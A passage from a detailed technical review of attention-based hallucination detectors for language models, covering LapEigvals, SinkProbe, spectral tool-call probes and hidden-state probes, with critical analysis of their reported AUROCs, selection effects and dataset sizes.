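Real features are correlated because neighbouring layers have similar attention graphs. If the 128 pairs behaved like only 20 independent ones, the best would reach about 0.59 on 300 answers instead of 0.62. Fresh test data removes the problem, because a useless score would average 0.5 on it.

AttentionScore has no weights to fit, so a given layer should do about equally well on the training and test answers. In the 2025 results for TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0, however, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.629 on the test answers and only 0.533 on the training answers. Binkowski and colleagues apparently chose the layer with the best test result. With at most 163 test answers, the best of 32 layers with no predictive value would reach about 0.59 by chance. On HaluEval, which has more than ten times as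 many questions, the AUROC was 0.642 on the test answers and 0.640 on the training answers.

### Is the tool-call detector training-free?

Noël calls the detector for tool calls training-free because it has no learned parameters. The argument for it is mainly that a supervised probe may need thousands of labelled examples for each new model or set of tools, whereas this detector needs only 50 to 100 to set a threshold. Noël also calls the detector for mathematical proofs training-free.

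The claim about weights is true. According to the paper's abstract, the method also works "without requiring any labeled training data", but labelled calls determine the statistic, layer, direction and threshold. The reproducibility notes mention a held-out set of 50 to 100 calls only for the thresholds, so it is unclear whether the layers and features were chosen using that set or all 1,000 calls.

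It's also unclear whether the test calls were separate from the calibration calls. The results include all 217 wrong calls among Llama's 1,000 general-domain calls. If Noël had set aside 50 to 100 of the 1,000 for calibration, only about 195 to 206 wrong calls would have remained for testing. So either the calibration calls came from outside the 1,000, or the results include them.

The paper also doesn't give the number of combinations Noël tried. For a model with 32 layers, an exhaustive search would cover 128 single features, 8,128 pairs, 341,376 triplets and about 265 million sets of five. The published results suggest a more limited search. On Llama's finance calls, the best pair had an AUROC of 0.817, the best triplet 0.748 and the best set of four 0.737. In an exhaustive search on the same data, a larger set should never do worse, because a rule can ignore the extra features.

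Another oddity in the Qwen results is that adding the HFER of layer 22 to a set of four features raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.875, although HFER by itself reached only 0.705 in its best layer. One feature can add that much if it complements the others, but a change in the rule for combining features would be a simpler explanation.

Selection can't explain the main results, though. The best sets of five features had AUROCs between 0.845 and 0.900 on 1,000 calls, while the same kind of search through noise would reach about 0.62. The best single features reached about 0.76 to 0.81, also far above the 0.56 expected from noise. So the attention graphs and hidden states clearly contain information about wrong tool calls.

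The headline result, for smoothness in layer 26 of Llama, is much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.541. The feature caught 98.2% of the wrong calls by flagging nearly every call. The best of 128 features with no predictive value would typically have a higher AUROC on the same number of calls. Noël chose this feature for its recall, but flagging every call would maximise recall, so he must also have required some minimum precision that he didn't state.

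The practical argument also holds only if users already know which features to use. The best features differed between the three models, and for Llama they differed between general and finance calls. A user with a new model and 100 labelled calls would have to search again. With so few calls, useless features can reach 0.71 alone and 0.84 in a set of five, so the search could easily pick the wrong ones.

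Setting only a threshold is more realistic, but 100 calls give only a rough idea of the detector's performance. If 20 are wrong and the detector catches all 20, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 86%. If 10 are wrong and it catches all 10, its true recall could be as low as 74%.

In Noël's proof experiments, the detector kept most of its accuracy when its layers and thresholds were chosen using separate data, so it would be fair to say that it needs few labels.

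A rule for choosing the detector in advance would further reduce the need for labels. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026), which links to the same code as the tool-call paper, recommends matching the detector to a model's depth and type of attention. Users can look up both properties without labelling any calls. The rule would still have to work on models that weren't used to find it.

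### How many labels a Laplacian probe needs

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of LapEigvals' accuracy comes from labels. The obvious experiment is to train the probe on 50, 100, 200 and more labeled answers from one dataset, and test it on the same held-out answers each time. Neither paper by Binkowski and colleagues includes this experiment.

The 2026 results offer indirect evidence, because the datasets vary in size. Five-fold cross-validation uses 80% of the labelled answers for training each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives:

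| Dataset | Training answers | AttentionScore | AttnLogDet | LapEigvals | LapEigvals' gain over AttentionScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 578 | 0.704 | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.053 |
| GSM8K | 1,038 | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.826 | 0.074 |
| NQ-Open | 2,303 | 0.677 | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.110 |
| SQuADv2 | 3,643 | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.129 |
| UMWP | 4,116 | 0.722 | 0.825 | 0.834 | 0.112 |
| HaluEval | 6,026 | 0.770 | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.108 |
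| TriviaQA | 7,674 | 0.678 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.196 |

The gain from training is smallest on the two smallest datasets and largest on the largest. We would expect this if the probe needs thousands of labels to do its best, but the datasets differ in much more than size. For example, GSM8K and UMWP contain maths problems, and the others contain factual or reading questions.

The total number of labels can also overstate how much training data there is for a rare class. Only 193 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,297 GSM8K answers were wrong, so each training set had about 154 hallucinations. Phi-3.5 had fewer, about 110. On Phi-3.5's answers, LapEigvals scored 0.775 and AttentionScore 0.741, with standard deviations of 0.047 and 0.069 across five folds. With so few wrong answers, the benefit of training is uncertain.

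On TruthfulQA, AttnLogDet did slightly better than LapEigvals despite having only one feature per head. The 2026 version of LapEigvals skips PCA, and its best result here used ten eigenvalues per head, so it fits 10,240 weights to 578 answers. Regularisation keeps this from failing completely, but a smaller feature set seems safer when labels are scarce. The comparison is also slightly biased towards LapEigvals, because Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of *k* and kept the one with the best cross-validation result.

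About 2,000 labels are enough for LapEigvals to beat the other two probes on TriviaQA, judging by the 2025 temperature experiment. Labels from a similar dataset can also replace some of the new ones, as the transfer from HaluEval to TriviaQA showed.

There is little evidence yet on whether a user with fewer than a few hundred labelled answers should choose a LapEigvals probe or a single score with a calibrated threshold. In Noël's test on 227 MATH solutions, which used the symmetrised Laplacian, a single threshold did at least as well as a trained classifier.

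## April 2026: the eigenvalues reread as attention-sink scores

The 2025 case for the directed Laplacian rested on an analogy with bottlenecks. In April 2026, two of the LapEigvals researchers, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, published a simpler interpretation with Adamczewski. Their paper, which appeared at the ICML conference, shows that the eigenvalues mainly measure how strongly each token acts as an attention sink. It also introduces SinkProbe, a detector that uses the sink scores directly.

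### What an attention sink is

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention from later tokens even though it carries little meaning. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues described the pattern in 2023. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found it across models that generate text from left to right, including small ones, and even when the input was random tokens.

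Attention sinks arise at least partly because of softmax. Each row of an attention map must sum to 1, so a head must distribute all its weight even when no earlier token is useful. It can put the surplus on the first token with little effect. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, this token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so attention to it adds little to a head's output. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, no sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger argument that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks.

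Sinks develop once a model has been trained effectively on enough data. They are less obvious at low learning rates, and their position depends on the training objective and the data. Some word tokens with little meaning can also become sinks.

Ordinary, correct text produces attention sinks too, so a detector can't identify hallucinations from the presence of a sink. It has to rely on differences in how strong the sinks are.

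### The identity

The sink score *s*ᵢ of token *i* is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens in one head. This is the same quantity as *d*ᵢ, the degree in the directed Laplacian, so each eigenvalue of that matrix is

$$\lambda_i = s_i - A_{ii}.$$

The 2026 paper gives the divisor in the sink score as *T* − *i*, which is zero for the last token. The 2025 formula correctly uses the number of non-zero entries in the column, *T* − *i* + 1.

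The identity holds only for the directed Laplacian. Binkowski and colleagues also connect sinks to AttentionScore: strong sinks tend to lower the log-determinant, because a token that attends more to a sink has less attention left for itself. The link isn't exact, since the token may instead attend less to other tokens.

A token near the end of the text can have a high sink score without being a sink in the usual sense. Suppose every token gives 0.1 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the token just before it. Ignoring the rest of the attention, the last two tokens each have a sink score of 0.1, while a token with 99 others after it has a score of 0.002. The scores differ because the attention a token receives is averaged over itself and all later tokens, which means only one or two tokens at the end of the text. The directed eigenvalues have the same bias towards the end. They are 0 for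 the last two tokens and −0.098 for the earlier one.

### What the identity means for bottlenecks

As an earlier example showed, a small shift of attention can change the Fiedler value without affecting the directed eigenvalues. A larger shift changes even the location of the bottleneck. Compare *A* with

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 & 0\\ 0.05 & 0.75 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0.65 & 0.15 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

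Here token 3 has moved 0.45 of its attention from token 1 to token 2, and token 4 has moved 0.45 from token 2 to token 1. The column sums and the diagonal stay the same. Direct calculation gives:

| | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Sink scores | 0.6, 0.4, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.15, 0.1 |
| Eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian | −0.4, 0.1, −0.05, 0 | −0.4, 0.1, −0.05, 0 |
| Eigenvalues of the symmetrised Laplacian | 0, 0.464, 0.787, 1.149 | 0, 0.374, 0.792, 1.234 |
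| Split with the lowest conductance | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | {1, 4} and {2, 3} |
| Conductance | 0.565 | 0.435 |

*B* has a tighter bottleneck than *A*, and its bottleneck separates different tokens. LapEigvals produces identical features for the two maps at every *k*, as do SinkProbe, AttnEigvals and AttnLogDet.

Every four-token map with these sink scores and self-attention weights differs from *A* by a shift of this kind. Across all such maps, the Fiedler value ranges from about 0.337 to 0.5. Longer texts leave many more weights free to vary. A 200-token map has 19,900 weights below the diagonal, and fixing every sink score and self-attention weight still leaves 19,503 of them free.

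The success of LapEigvals is therefore not evidence that bottlenecks cause hallucinations, but it doesn't rule that out. Sinks and bottlenecks may occur together in trained models, even though the mathematics doesn't require it.

A head that does almost nothing can still have a high Fiedler value. As an extreme case, suppose each token after the first gives a share *p* of its attention to token 1 and the rest to itself. The symmetrised graph is then a star with token 1 at its centre, and its Fiedler value is *p*/2. With *p* = 0.9 this is 0.45, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a long text, and the graph has no bottleneck. Yet the later tokens exchange no information in this head, even through token 1, because the causal mask allows token 1 to attend only to itself.

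This calculation suggests that stronger first-token sinks would tend to raise the Fiedler values of wrong answers. Noël reported lower values for invalid proofs and wrong tool calls, so stronger sinks alone are unlikely to explain those results.

Features computed along the rows of an attention map can separate *A* from *B*. For example, in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each head's attention is from an even distribution. For token 3, that divergence is 0.07 in *A* and 0.41 in *B*. A logistic regression on these divergences predicted answer correctness about as well as existing uncertainty methods. Like the Laplacian features, the method needs only a single pass.

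### Why the largest sink drops out of LapEigvals

The first token attends only to itself, so its eigenvalue is *s*₁ − 1, which is never positive. Its magnitude is the average share of attention that tokens give to tokens other than the first. In *A* those shares are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The eigenvalue is therefore −0.4, the lowest in the example, even though token 1 is the largest sink.

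Another token can rank below the first token only if its self-attention exceeds its sink score by an even larger amount, which is uncommon when self-attention weights are small. LapEigvals therefore usually discards the largest sink, unless the text is barely longer than *k* tokens. The eigenvalues it keeps still carry some indirect information about that sink, because attention that goes to the first token can't go to the others.

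The remaining features come mostly from weaker sinks and from tokens near the end of the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, describes a class of sinks that differ fundamentally from the familiar kind, so the weaker sinks may not simply be smaller versions of the first one. More of LapEigvals' accuracy may come from these secondary sinks than from the first token, but Binkowski and his co-authors don't test this in either paper.

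### SinkProbe against LapEigvals

SinkProbe sorts each head's sink scores, keeps the *k* largest and feeds the kept scores from all heads to a logistic regression. The only difference from LapEigvals is that SinkProbe does not subtract self-attention, so the first token is included again. For *A* with *k* = 2, SinkProbe uses tokens 1 and 2, while LapEigvals uses tokens 2 and 4.

Binkowski and colleagues tested both probes on the same five folds of each dataset, without PCA. They dropped CoQA from the 2025 datasets and added two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and UMWP. UMWP stands for "unanswerable math word problem", though the paper describes it as university-level. They also added a fourth model, Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters.

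The table gives SinkProbe's AUROC first and LapEigvals' second. Bold marks the cells where SinkProbe's lead is larger than the standard deviation of either probe across the five folds.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | **0.845 / 0.825** | **0.854 / 0.775** | 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.811 / 0.804 |
| HaluEval | 0.847 / 0.837 | **0.846 / 0.822** | **0.890 / 0.878** | **0.849 / 0.831** |
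| NQ-Open | **0.758 / 0.736** | 0.821 / 0.820 | 0.789 / 0.787 | 0.787 / 0.765 |
| SQuADv2 | **0.769 / 0.753** | 0.764 / 0.767 | 0.798 / 0.785 | 0.790 / 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 / 0.824 | **0.877 / 0.859** | about 0.883 / 0.874 | **0.878 / 0.860** |
| TruthfulQA | 0.785 / 0.748 | 0.761 / 0.755 | 0.778 / 0.757 | 0.821 / 0.806 |
| UMWP | **0.757 / 0.720** | **0.896 / 0.862** | **0.879 / 0.834** | **0.876 / 0.847** |

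The figure of about 0.883 is calculated from the 1.0% improvement over the next-best method that the paper reports for that cell.

SinkProbe scores higher in 26 of the 28 cells, and its average lead across all 28 is 0.019. The lead exceeds the fold-to-fold spread in 13 cells, and in 8 of those it also exceeds the sum of the two probes' standard deviations. In the other two cells SinkProbe scores lower by 0.002 and 0.003, differences too small to matter.

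This is a cautious way to compare the probes, which share the same folds. An easy fold probably raises both scores, so the difference between them should vary less than either score alone. The differences for each fold would settle this, but the paper gives only averages. SinkProbe's lead in almost every cell is better evidence than any single result, although the cells aren't independent because the four models answer the same questions.

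The advantage is largest on maths, averaging 0.031 on GSM8K and UMWP and 0.014 on the other five datasets. It is larger than the spread for all four models on UMWP, but for none of them on TruthfulQA, which has fewer than 820 valid answers per model.

### The other attention baselines

SinkProbe has the highest AUROC of the seven methods in 23 of the 28 cases, by the paper's count. In those 23 cases, it beats the best competitor by only 0.010 on average. The closest competitor is often LookbackLens or the topological detector MTopDiv, which use other features of the same attention maps.

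The largest of the five losses is on UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, where AttnLogDet reached 0.809, SinkProbe 0.757, LapEigvals 0.720 and AttnEigvals 0.704. AttentionScore, which is untrained, reached 0.702, almost the same as AttnEigvals.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain AttnLogDet's advantage. SinkProbe used 100 features per head and AttnLogDet only one, but Binkowski and colleagues also tried much smaller values of *k*, down to 1, and none did better. AttnLogDet is the only one of the four trained probes that uses the self-attention of every token in the text, so the top-*k* lists may have left out something useful. This is doubtful as a general rule, because AttnLogDet has no comparable advantage on UMWP with the other three models.

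SinkProbe's other losses were to MTopDiv on Phi-3.5's answers to SQuADv2 (by 0.016) and TruthfulQA (by 0.036), to LookbackLens on Mistral-Nemo's GSM8K answers (by 0.030), and to LapEigvals on Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K answers (by 0.002). The two GSM8K datasets contain only 153 and 193 wrong answers, so those results are especially uncertain.

The new experiments also retest the original claim for the Laplacian. LapEigvals beats AttnEigvals in 23 of the 28 cells, and its average lead over all cells is 0.019, down from 0.028 in 2025. The smaller lead fits the suspicion that the old prompt's fixed examples lowered AttnEigvals' scores, though the datasets and models also changed. Replacing self-attention with the directed Laplacian's eigenvalues gains about as much as then replacing those eigenvalues with plain sink scores. Received attention seems to be the useful part, and the subtraction that makes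 the matrix a Laplacian appears to hurt detection more than it helps.

That conclusion would be firmer if SinkProbe had also been tested without the first token. Removing the subtraction both restores the first token and changes every other token's score, so the comparison can't show which change matters.

Both papers probably list the wrong sizes for some datasets. Binkowski and colleagues list 7,983 questions for TriviaQA and 9,960 for SQuADv2, the same sizes as in the 2025 paper. But their counts of valid and invalid answers add up to 9,960 for TriviaQA and 5,928 for SQuADv2, and 5,928 is the size the 2025 paper gives for CoQA. The sizes of the three datasets were probably mixed up. If so, the 2025 tests on TriviaQA used more answers than stated.

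### Which sinks carry the signal

SinkProbe's performance improves sharply between two and five scores per head and comes close to its best with fewer than ten. The largest sink is almost always in the prompt, typically the beginning-of-text marker, while lower-ranked sinks increasingly come from the answer. Binkowski and colleagues take this to suggest that lower-ranked sinks, often in the answer, are crucial for detecting hallucinations.

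The shift towards the answer is strongest on GSM8K, and two simpler causes could contribute to it. Answers to multi-step maths problems tend to be long, so more of the tokens belong to the answer. The sink score also favours tokens near the end, as the earlier calculation showed.

The first token's score has the opposite limitation, because most of it is fixed before the model writes anything. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 10, about 91% of the weights in the average come from prompt tokens, and the causal mask prevents the answer from changing them. A probe that relies on this score may mostly be detecting difficult questions. The poor transfer to TruthfulQA had already raised this possibility.

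Sink scores average attention over the whole text, so the experiments can't show whether attention gets "trapped on specific words" right before a model hallucinates, as Binkowski and colleagues say in the paper's lay summary. The phrase "specific words" also fits poorly with the most frequent top-ranked sinks, which were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers for both correct and hallucinated answers.

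To find the most useful features, Binkowski and colleagues trained a sparse probe, a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They did this for two models and four datasets, with ten sink scores per head, and report that performance stayed comparable:

| Model | Features | GSM8K | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6,720 | 38 | 204 | 58 | 228 |
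| Mistral-Nemo | 12,800 | 82 | 510 | 110 | 177 |

The probe kept between 1% and 4% of the features after rounding. They came from many layers, with the middle and final ones contributing most. A few dozen features can therefore be enough, so a detector would need less compute and be easier to inspect.

Other heads may also respond to hallucinations, because this kind of penalty tends to keep one of several heads that carry similar information and drop the rest. The number of features kept also depends on the amount of data. At a fixed penalty strength, more examples make the penalty relatively weaker, and the probe kept the fewest features on the two smallest datasets. SHAP, another way of measuring importance, spread it over more features, although its top features largely overlapped with those of the sparse probe.

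The layer analysis sums the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't show whether stronger sinks raise or lower the predicted probability of hallucination. It therefore can't support the paper's broader idea that hallucination involves a shift from attention spread over the input to attention concentrated on sinks.

### Value vectors

An attention sink whose value vector has a large norm can dominate a head's output at many positions. Binkowski and colleagues call such sinks computationally active and argue that their probe relies mainly on these sinks.

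Their evidence is indirect. They measured the length of the attention output at the tokens that the sparse probe's features pointed to, and compared hallucinated with correct answers layer by layer. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, the difference in attention-output length and the probe's weights both peaked in the middle layers. They acknowledge that the two diverge in some other layers.

Output length is an imperfect substitute for the length of a value vector. Two value vectors of length 1, each with a weight of 0.5, produce an output of length 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The output at a sink's own position also mixes in the values of other tokens the sink attends to, so it doesn't measure what the sink contributes to later tokens. The output is always the same as the value vector only for the first token, which attends only to itself.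 A more direct test would multiply the length of each sink's value vector by the attention the sink receives from each later token.

The argument also seems to conflict with the paper's finding that the largest sink alone provides a strong signal. That sink is usually the first token, whose value vectors tend to be short. One possible explanation is that its score measures how idle a head is. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and all others have length 2. A token that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token gets an output of length at most 0.29, while one that gives 0.5 can get an output of length up to 1.05. A probe could then learn from an inactive sink because its score reflects how much the head attends to other tokens.

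Binkowski and colleagues caution that sink scores correlate with hallucinations but don't establish that sinks cause them. They propose changing the sinks, for example by disabling heads, and checking whether the model hallucinates less without getting worse at its tasks. Disabling a head also removes its other functions, so any drop in hallucinations would need to be compared with the effect of disabling other heads. Models trained with sigmoid attention offer another test. If these models lack sinks but hallucinate as often as otherwise similar softmax models, sinks are unlikely to be a major cause.

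## 2025 to 2026: comparisons with hidden-state and other attention-graph detectors

LapEigvals and SinkProbe have mostly been compared with other features of the same attention maps. The LapEigvals abstract claims the best results only "among attention-based methods". A forward pass also produces hidden states, which take far less memory to collect, so a detector that needs attention maps should have some advantage over one that uses hidden states.

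The evidence so far doesn't show a clear advantage for Laplacian eigenvalues. In the closest comparison, on tool calls, probes built on the symmetrised Laplacian perform about as well as a hidden-state probe. A version of LapEigvals matches the hidden-state probe on two models and does much worse on two others.

### What a hidden-state probe reads

A hidden state includes the output of the attention heads, so it reflects the value vectors as well as the attention weights, while an attention map contains only the weights.

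Choosing which hidden-state vectors to use is difficult. Binkowski and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues, who found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in particular tokens and that the choice of token and layer strongly affects detection. LapEigvals largely avoids this choice by using information from every layer and token.

Tool calls have a fixed structure, which makes it easy to choose the tokens to probe. A hidden-state probe can read the function name, the argument values and the closing bracket in every call. Answers to ordinary questions lack this structure, so a good result on tool calls may overstate how well the same kind of probe would do elsewhere.

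### The tool-call comparison

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026), by Noël and three co-authors from Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, tests both kinds of probe on the same data. For each of seven models, they took 750 to 1,000 examples from the Glaive function-calling dataset and labelled a call as wrong if it failed an automatic check against the correct one. They split the examples into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, keeping examples with the same correct call in the same set so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising calls.

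The hidden-state probe joins three vectors from each of eight evenly spaced layers: one for the function name, one averaged over the argument values, and one for the closing delimiter. A neural network with 512 hidden units turns them into a score.

The two spectral probes use the five statistics from Noël's earlier papers, computed in each layer from the symmetrised Laplacian. The per-layer probe gives all of these values to a set of decision trees, so it can learn, for example, that a low Fiedler value in layer 12 suggests hallucination. The trajectory probe summarises each statistic across the layers by its mean, slope and other measures, then applies logistic regression.

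The table gives AUROCs on the test calls. The last column is for a weighted average of a hidden-state score and a spectral score. Noël and his co-authors ran LapEigvals on only four of the models.

| Model | Hidden states | Per-layer spectral | Trajectory spectral | LapEigvals | Hidden and spectral combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.772 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 | | 0.967 |
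| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.947 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.623 | 0.948 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 | | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 | | 0.913 |

The hidden-state probe beats the per-layer spectral probe on four models and loses on three, with an average AUROC of 0.926 against 0.920. Each test set has only about 110 to 150 calls, and the two probes' 95% confidence intervals overlap for every model. For Llama-3.2-3B, where the paper emphasises the spectral probe's win, the intervals are 0.922 to 0.985 for the spectral probe and 0.908 to 0.980 for the hidden-state probe. Comparing the probes call by call would be more sensitive than comparing intervals, but the spectral probe's lead of 0.010 on this model would probably still be too small to detect.

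LapEigvals is within 0.003 of the hidden-state probe on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.048 behind it on Llama-3.2-3B. With so few test calls, neither difference is reliable. LapEigvals is also behind by 0.150 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.325 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and the small test sets can't explain differences that large.

They could still come from the implementation. The paper's main text says only that the baseline uses "top-k eigenvalues", which could mean those of either Laplacian. LapEigvals was also trained on at most 700 calls, and the 2026 results on question answering suggested that its advantage over simpler scores is smallest when labels are scarce.

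### Is the spectral probe really reading attention alone?

Noël and his co-authors say their spectral probes need no access to hidden states. This conflicts with the definitions in Noël's earlier papers, where only the Fiedler value is computed from attention alone.

If those definitions still apply, four of the five statistics combine attention with hidden states. LapEigvals would then be the only Laplacian method in the table that uses only attention, and the near-tie would be weak evidence about whether attention can replace hidden states. Running the per-layer probe with the Fiedler values alone would answer that question.

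### Does the best detector depend on model size?

The paper recommends the per-layer spectral probe for models of up to 3 billion parameters and for those of at least 14 billion, and the trajectory probe at 8 billion. The results don't support such a precise rule. The hidden-state probe has the highest AUROC on three of the four models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the recommendations for 8 billion and for at least 14 billion each depend on a single model.

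A second experiment used only Llama models, with about 437 calls for each and eight layers for every detector:

| Model | Hidden states | Per-layer spectral | Trajectory spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

In the second experiment, the hidden-state probe scores highest on all three models, and the per-layer spectral probe outperforms the trajectory probe at 8 billion parameters. The hidden-state probe's score on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.848 in the first experiment to 0.916 in the second, which the paper attributes to variation from the smaller sample. This increase of 0.068 is larger than any difference between the hidden-state and per-layer probes in the first table.

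The Llama experiment suggests that hidden-state probes are less affected by limited data. On Llama-3.2-1B, the hidden-state AUROC fell by 0.036 from the first experiment, while the per-layer spectral AUROC fell by 0.348. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hidden-state probe had used eight layers from the start, while the spectral probes lost at least half of theirs. Fewer calls and fewer layers could each explain part of the spectral drop.

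Both spectral probes improved with model size in this experiment. The paper attributes this to scale alone, but the 8-billion-parameter model ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so size wasn't the only difference. Three models from one family are also too few to predict what happens at 70 billion parameters, where the paper suggests the per-layer probe may outperform the other.

The paper's explanation for the trajectory probe's failure on Phi-4 Mini is also doubtful. It is that the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and that this sharing produces identical rows in the attention map and makes the Laplacian nearly singular. But heads that share keys still have their own queries, so their maps differ. Each row of a map also belongs to a different token, so sharing between heads would not make the rows identical. The Llama models use grouped-query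 attention too, and the trajectory probe reached 0.856 to 0.896 on them in the first experiment. An error in the features for Phi-4 Mini seems at least as likely.

### What happens when both kinds of feature are combined

For the combined score, the researchers tried 41 weights and kept the one that worked best on the validation calls. The combined score beat the better single probe on only one model, by 0.004, so they conclude that merging "never helps".

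This standard is hard to meet because the better single probe is known only after looking at the test results, while the combination's weight had to be chosen beforehand. Someone who had to pick one method for all seven models would do best with the combination, which averages 0.933, compared with 0.926 for hidden states and 0.920 for the per-layer spectral probe. The differences are small, but they favor the combination, contrary to the paper's advice.

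On a harder benchmark, BFCL, each example requires several tool calls. The combination again has the highest average, although the intervals are very wide:

| Model | Hidden states | Per-layer spectral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.898 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.800 | 0.742 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

Combining the probes raises AUROC by 0.038 over the better single probe on Qwen and avoids the weak hidden-state result on Llama-3.1-8B. The combination therefore seems more useful for guarding against a poor choice of probe than for reaching a much higher AUROC.

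The two signals seem to overlap a lot. If the scores followed bell curves and the two probes made independent errors, combining them on Phi-4 would give an AUROC of about 0.96. The observed AUROC was 0.913, slightly below that of the per-layer spectral probe alone.

The paper also reports that 14% to 31% of the wrong calls in the test sets were caught only by the per-layer probe, and at most 7% only by the hidden-state probe. These percentages depend on the thresholds, because a probe with a looser threshold catches more errors that the other misses but also raises more false alarms. Comparing the probes at the same false-alarm rate would show how many of the extra detections are useful.

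### Laplacian features in a score without labels

*MMD-Flagger* generates five answers at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0, and measures how far their features are from those of the original answer. It measures this distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples using a similarity function called a kernel. With a linear kernel, this is equivalent to comparing the average feature vectors of the two sets.

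The method then plots the distance against temperature. The hypothesis is that the curve rises steadily or dips only slightly for a reliable answer, and forms a deep U for a hallucination. The depth of the dip is the hallucination score, so the method needs no trained classifier.

On MUCH, a multilingual dataset of factual claims, the linear version had these AUROCs:

| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
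|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.555 | 0.473 | 0.362 |
| Average hidden state | 0.508 | 0.567 | 0.408 |
| Raw attention, top 10 | 0.529 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| Raw attention, top 100 | 0.509 | 0.457 | 0.394 |
| LapEigvals, top 10 | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.742 |
| LapEigvals, top 100 | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.558 |

The Laplacian features do best on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. On Gemma, going from 10 to 100 eigenvalues lowers the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.558, and someone without labels wouldn't know how many to use. A Gaussian kernel gives 0.471 and 0.500 for the same two sets of features. The best result on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.637, comes from word embeddings, which contain no information about attention.

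An AUROC below 0.5 can still indicate a usable signal. The last token's hidden state has an AUROC of 0.362 on Gemma. Reversing the sign would raise this to 0.638, which is still below 0.742, but the difference would shrink from 0.380 to 0.104.

Readers can infer little about LapEigvals as a probe from either a strong or a weak result here, because the score measures changes between repeated answers, whereas a probe learns which heads differ between right and wrong answers. MMD-Flagger also omits PCA. In an unweighted distance, the heads and eigenvalues that vary most have the greatest influence, even if they are unrelated to correctness.

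The paper also reports an ensemble of feature types, which reached 0.624 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.754 on Gemma, only 0.002 and 0.012 above the best LapEigvals results. The ensemble uses a different formula to score the curves, so this small gain may not come from combining features.

### Transfer to an unseen model

All the trained probes above learn from labelled answers by the model they will monitor. In *CHORD* (2026), Deng, Fang and colleagues tested whether a detector could learn from other models' labelled answers instead. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven benchmarks covering questions, maths, code and tool calls. For example, they trained a detector only on Qwen and Ministral models, then tested it on a Llama model. They counted explicit refusals to answer as truthful, whereas Binkowski and colleagues discarded refusals.

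For the six Llama and Qwen targets, the average AUROCs over the seven benchmarks fell in these ranges:

| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals, modified | Attention | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy probes | Hidden states | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 0.69 to 0.72 |
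| CHORD | Relations between hidden states | 0.79 to 0.83 |

Both LapEigvals and the hidden-state probes are useless in this test. This is unsurprising for hidden states, because there is no reason for the 17th number in a Llama vector to mean the same thing as the 17th number in a Qwen vector. A weight learned for one is therefore arbitrary for the other.

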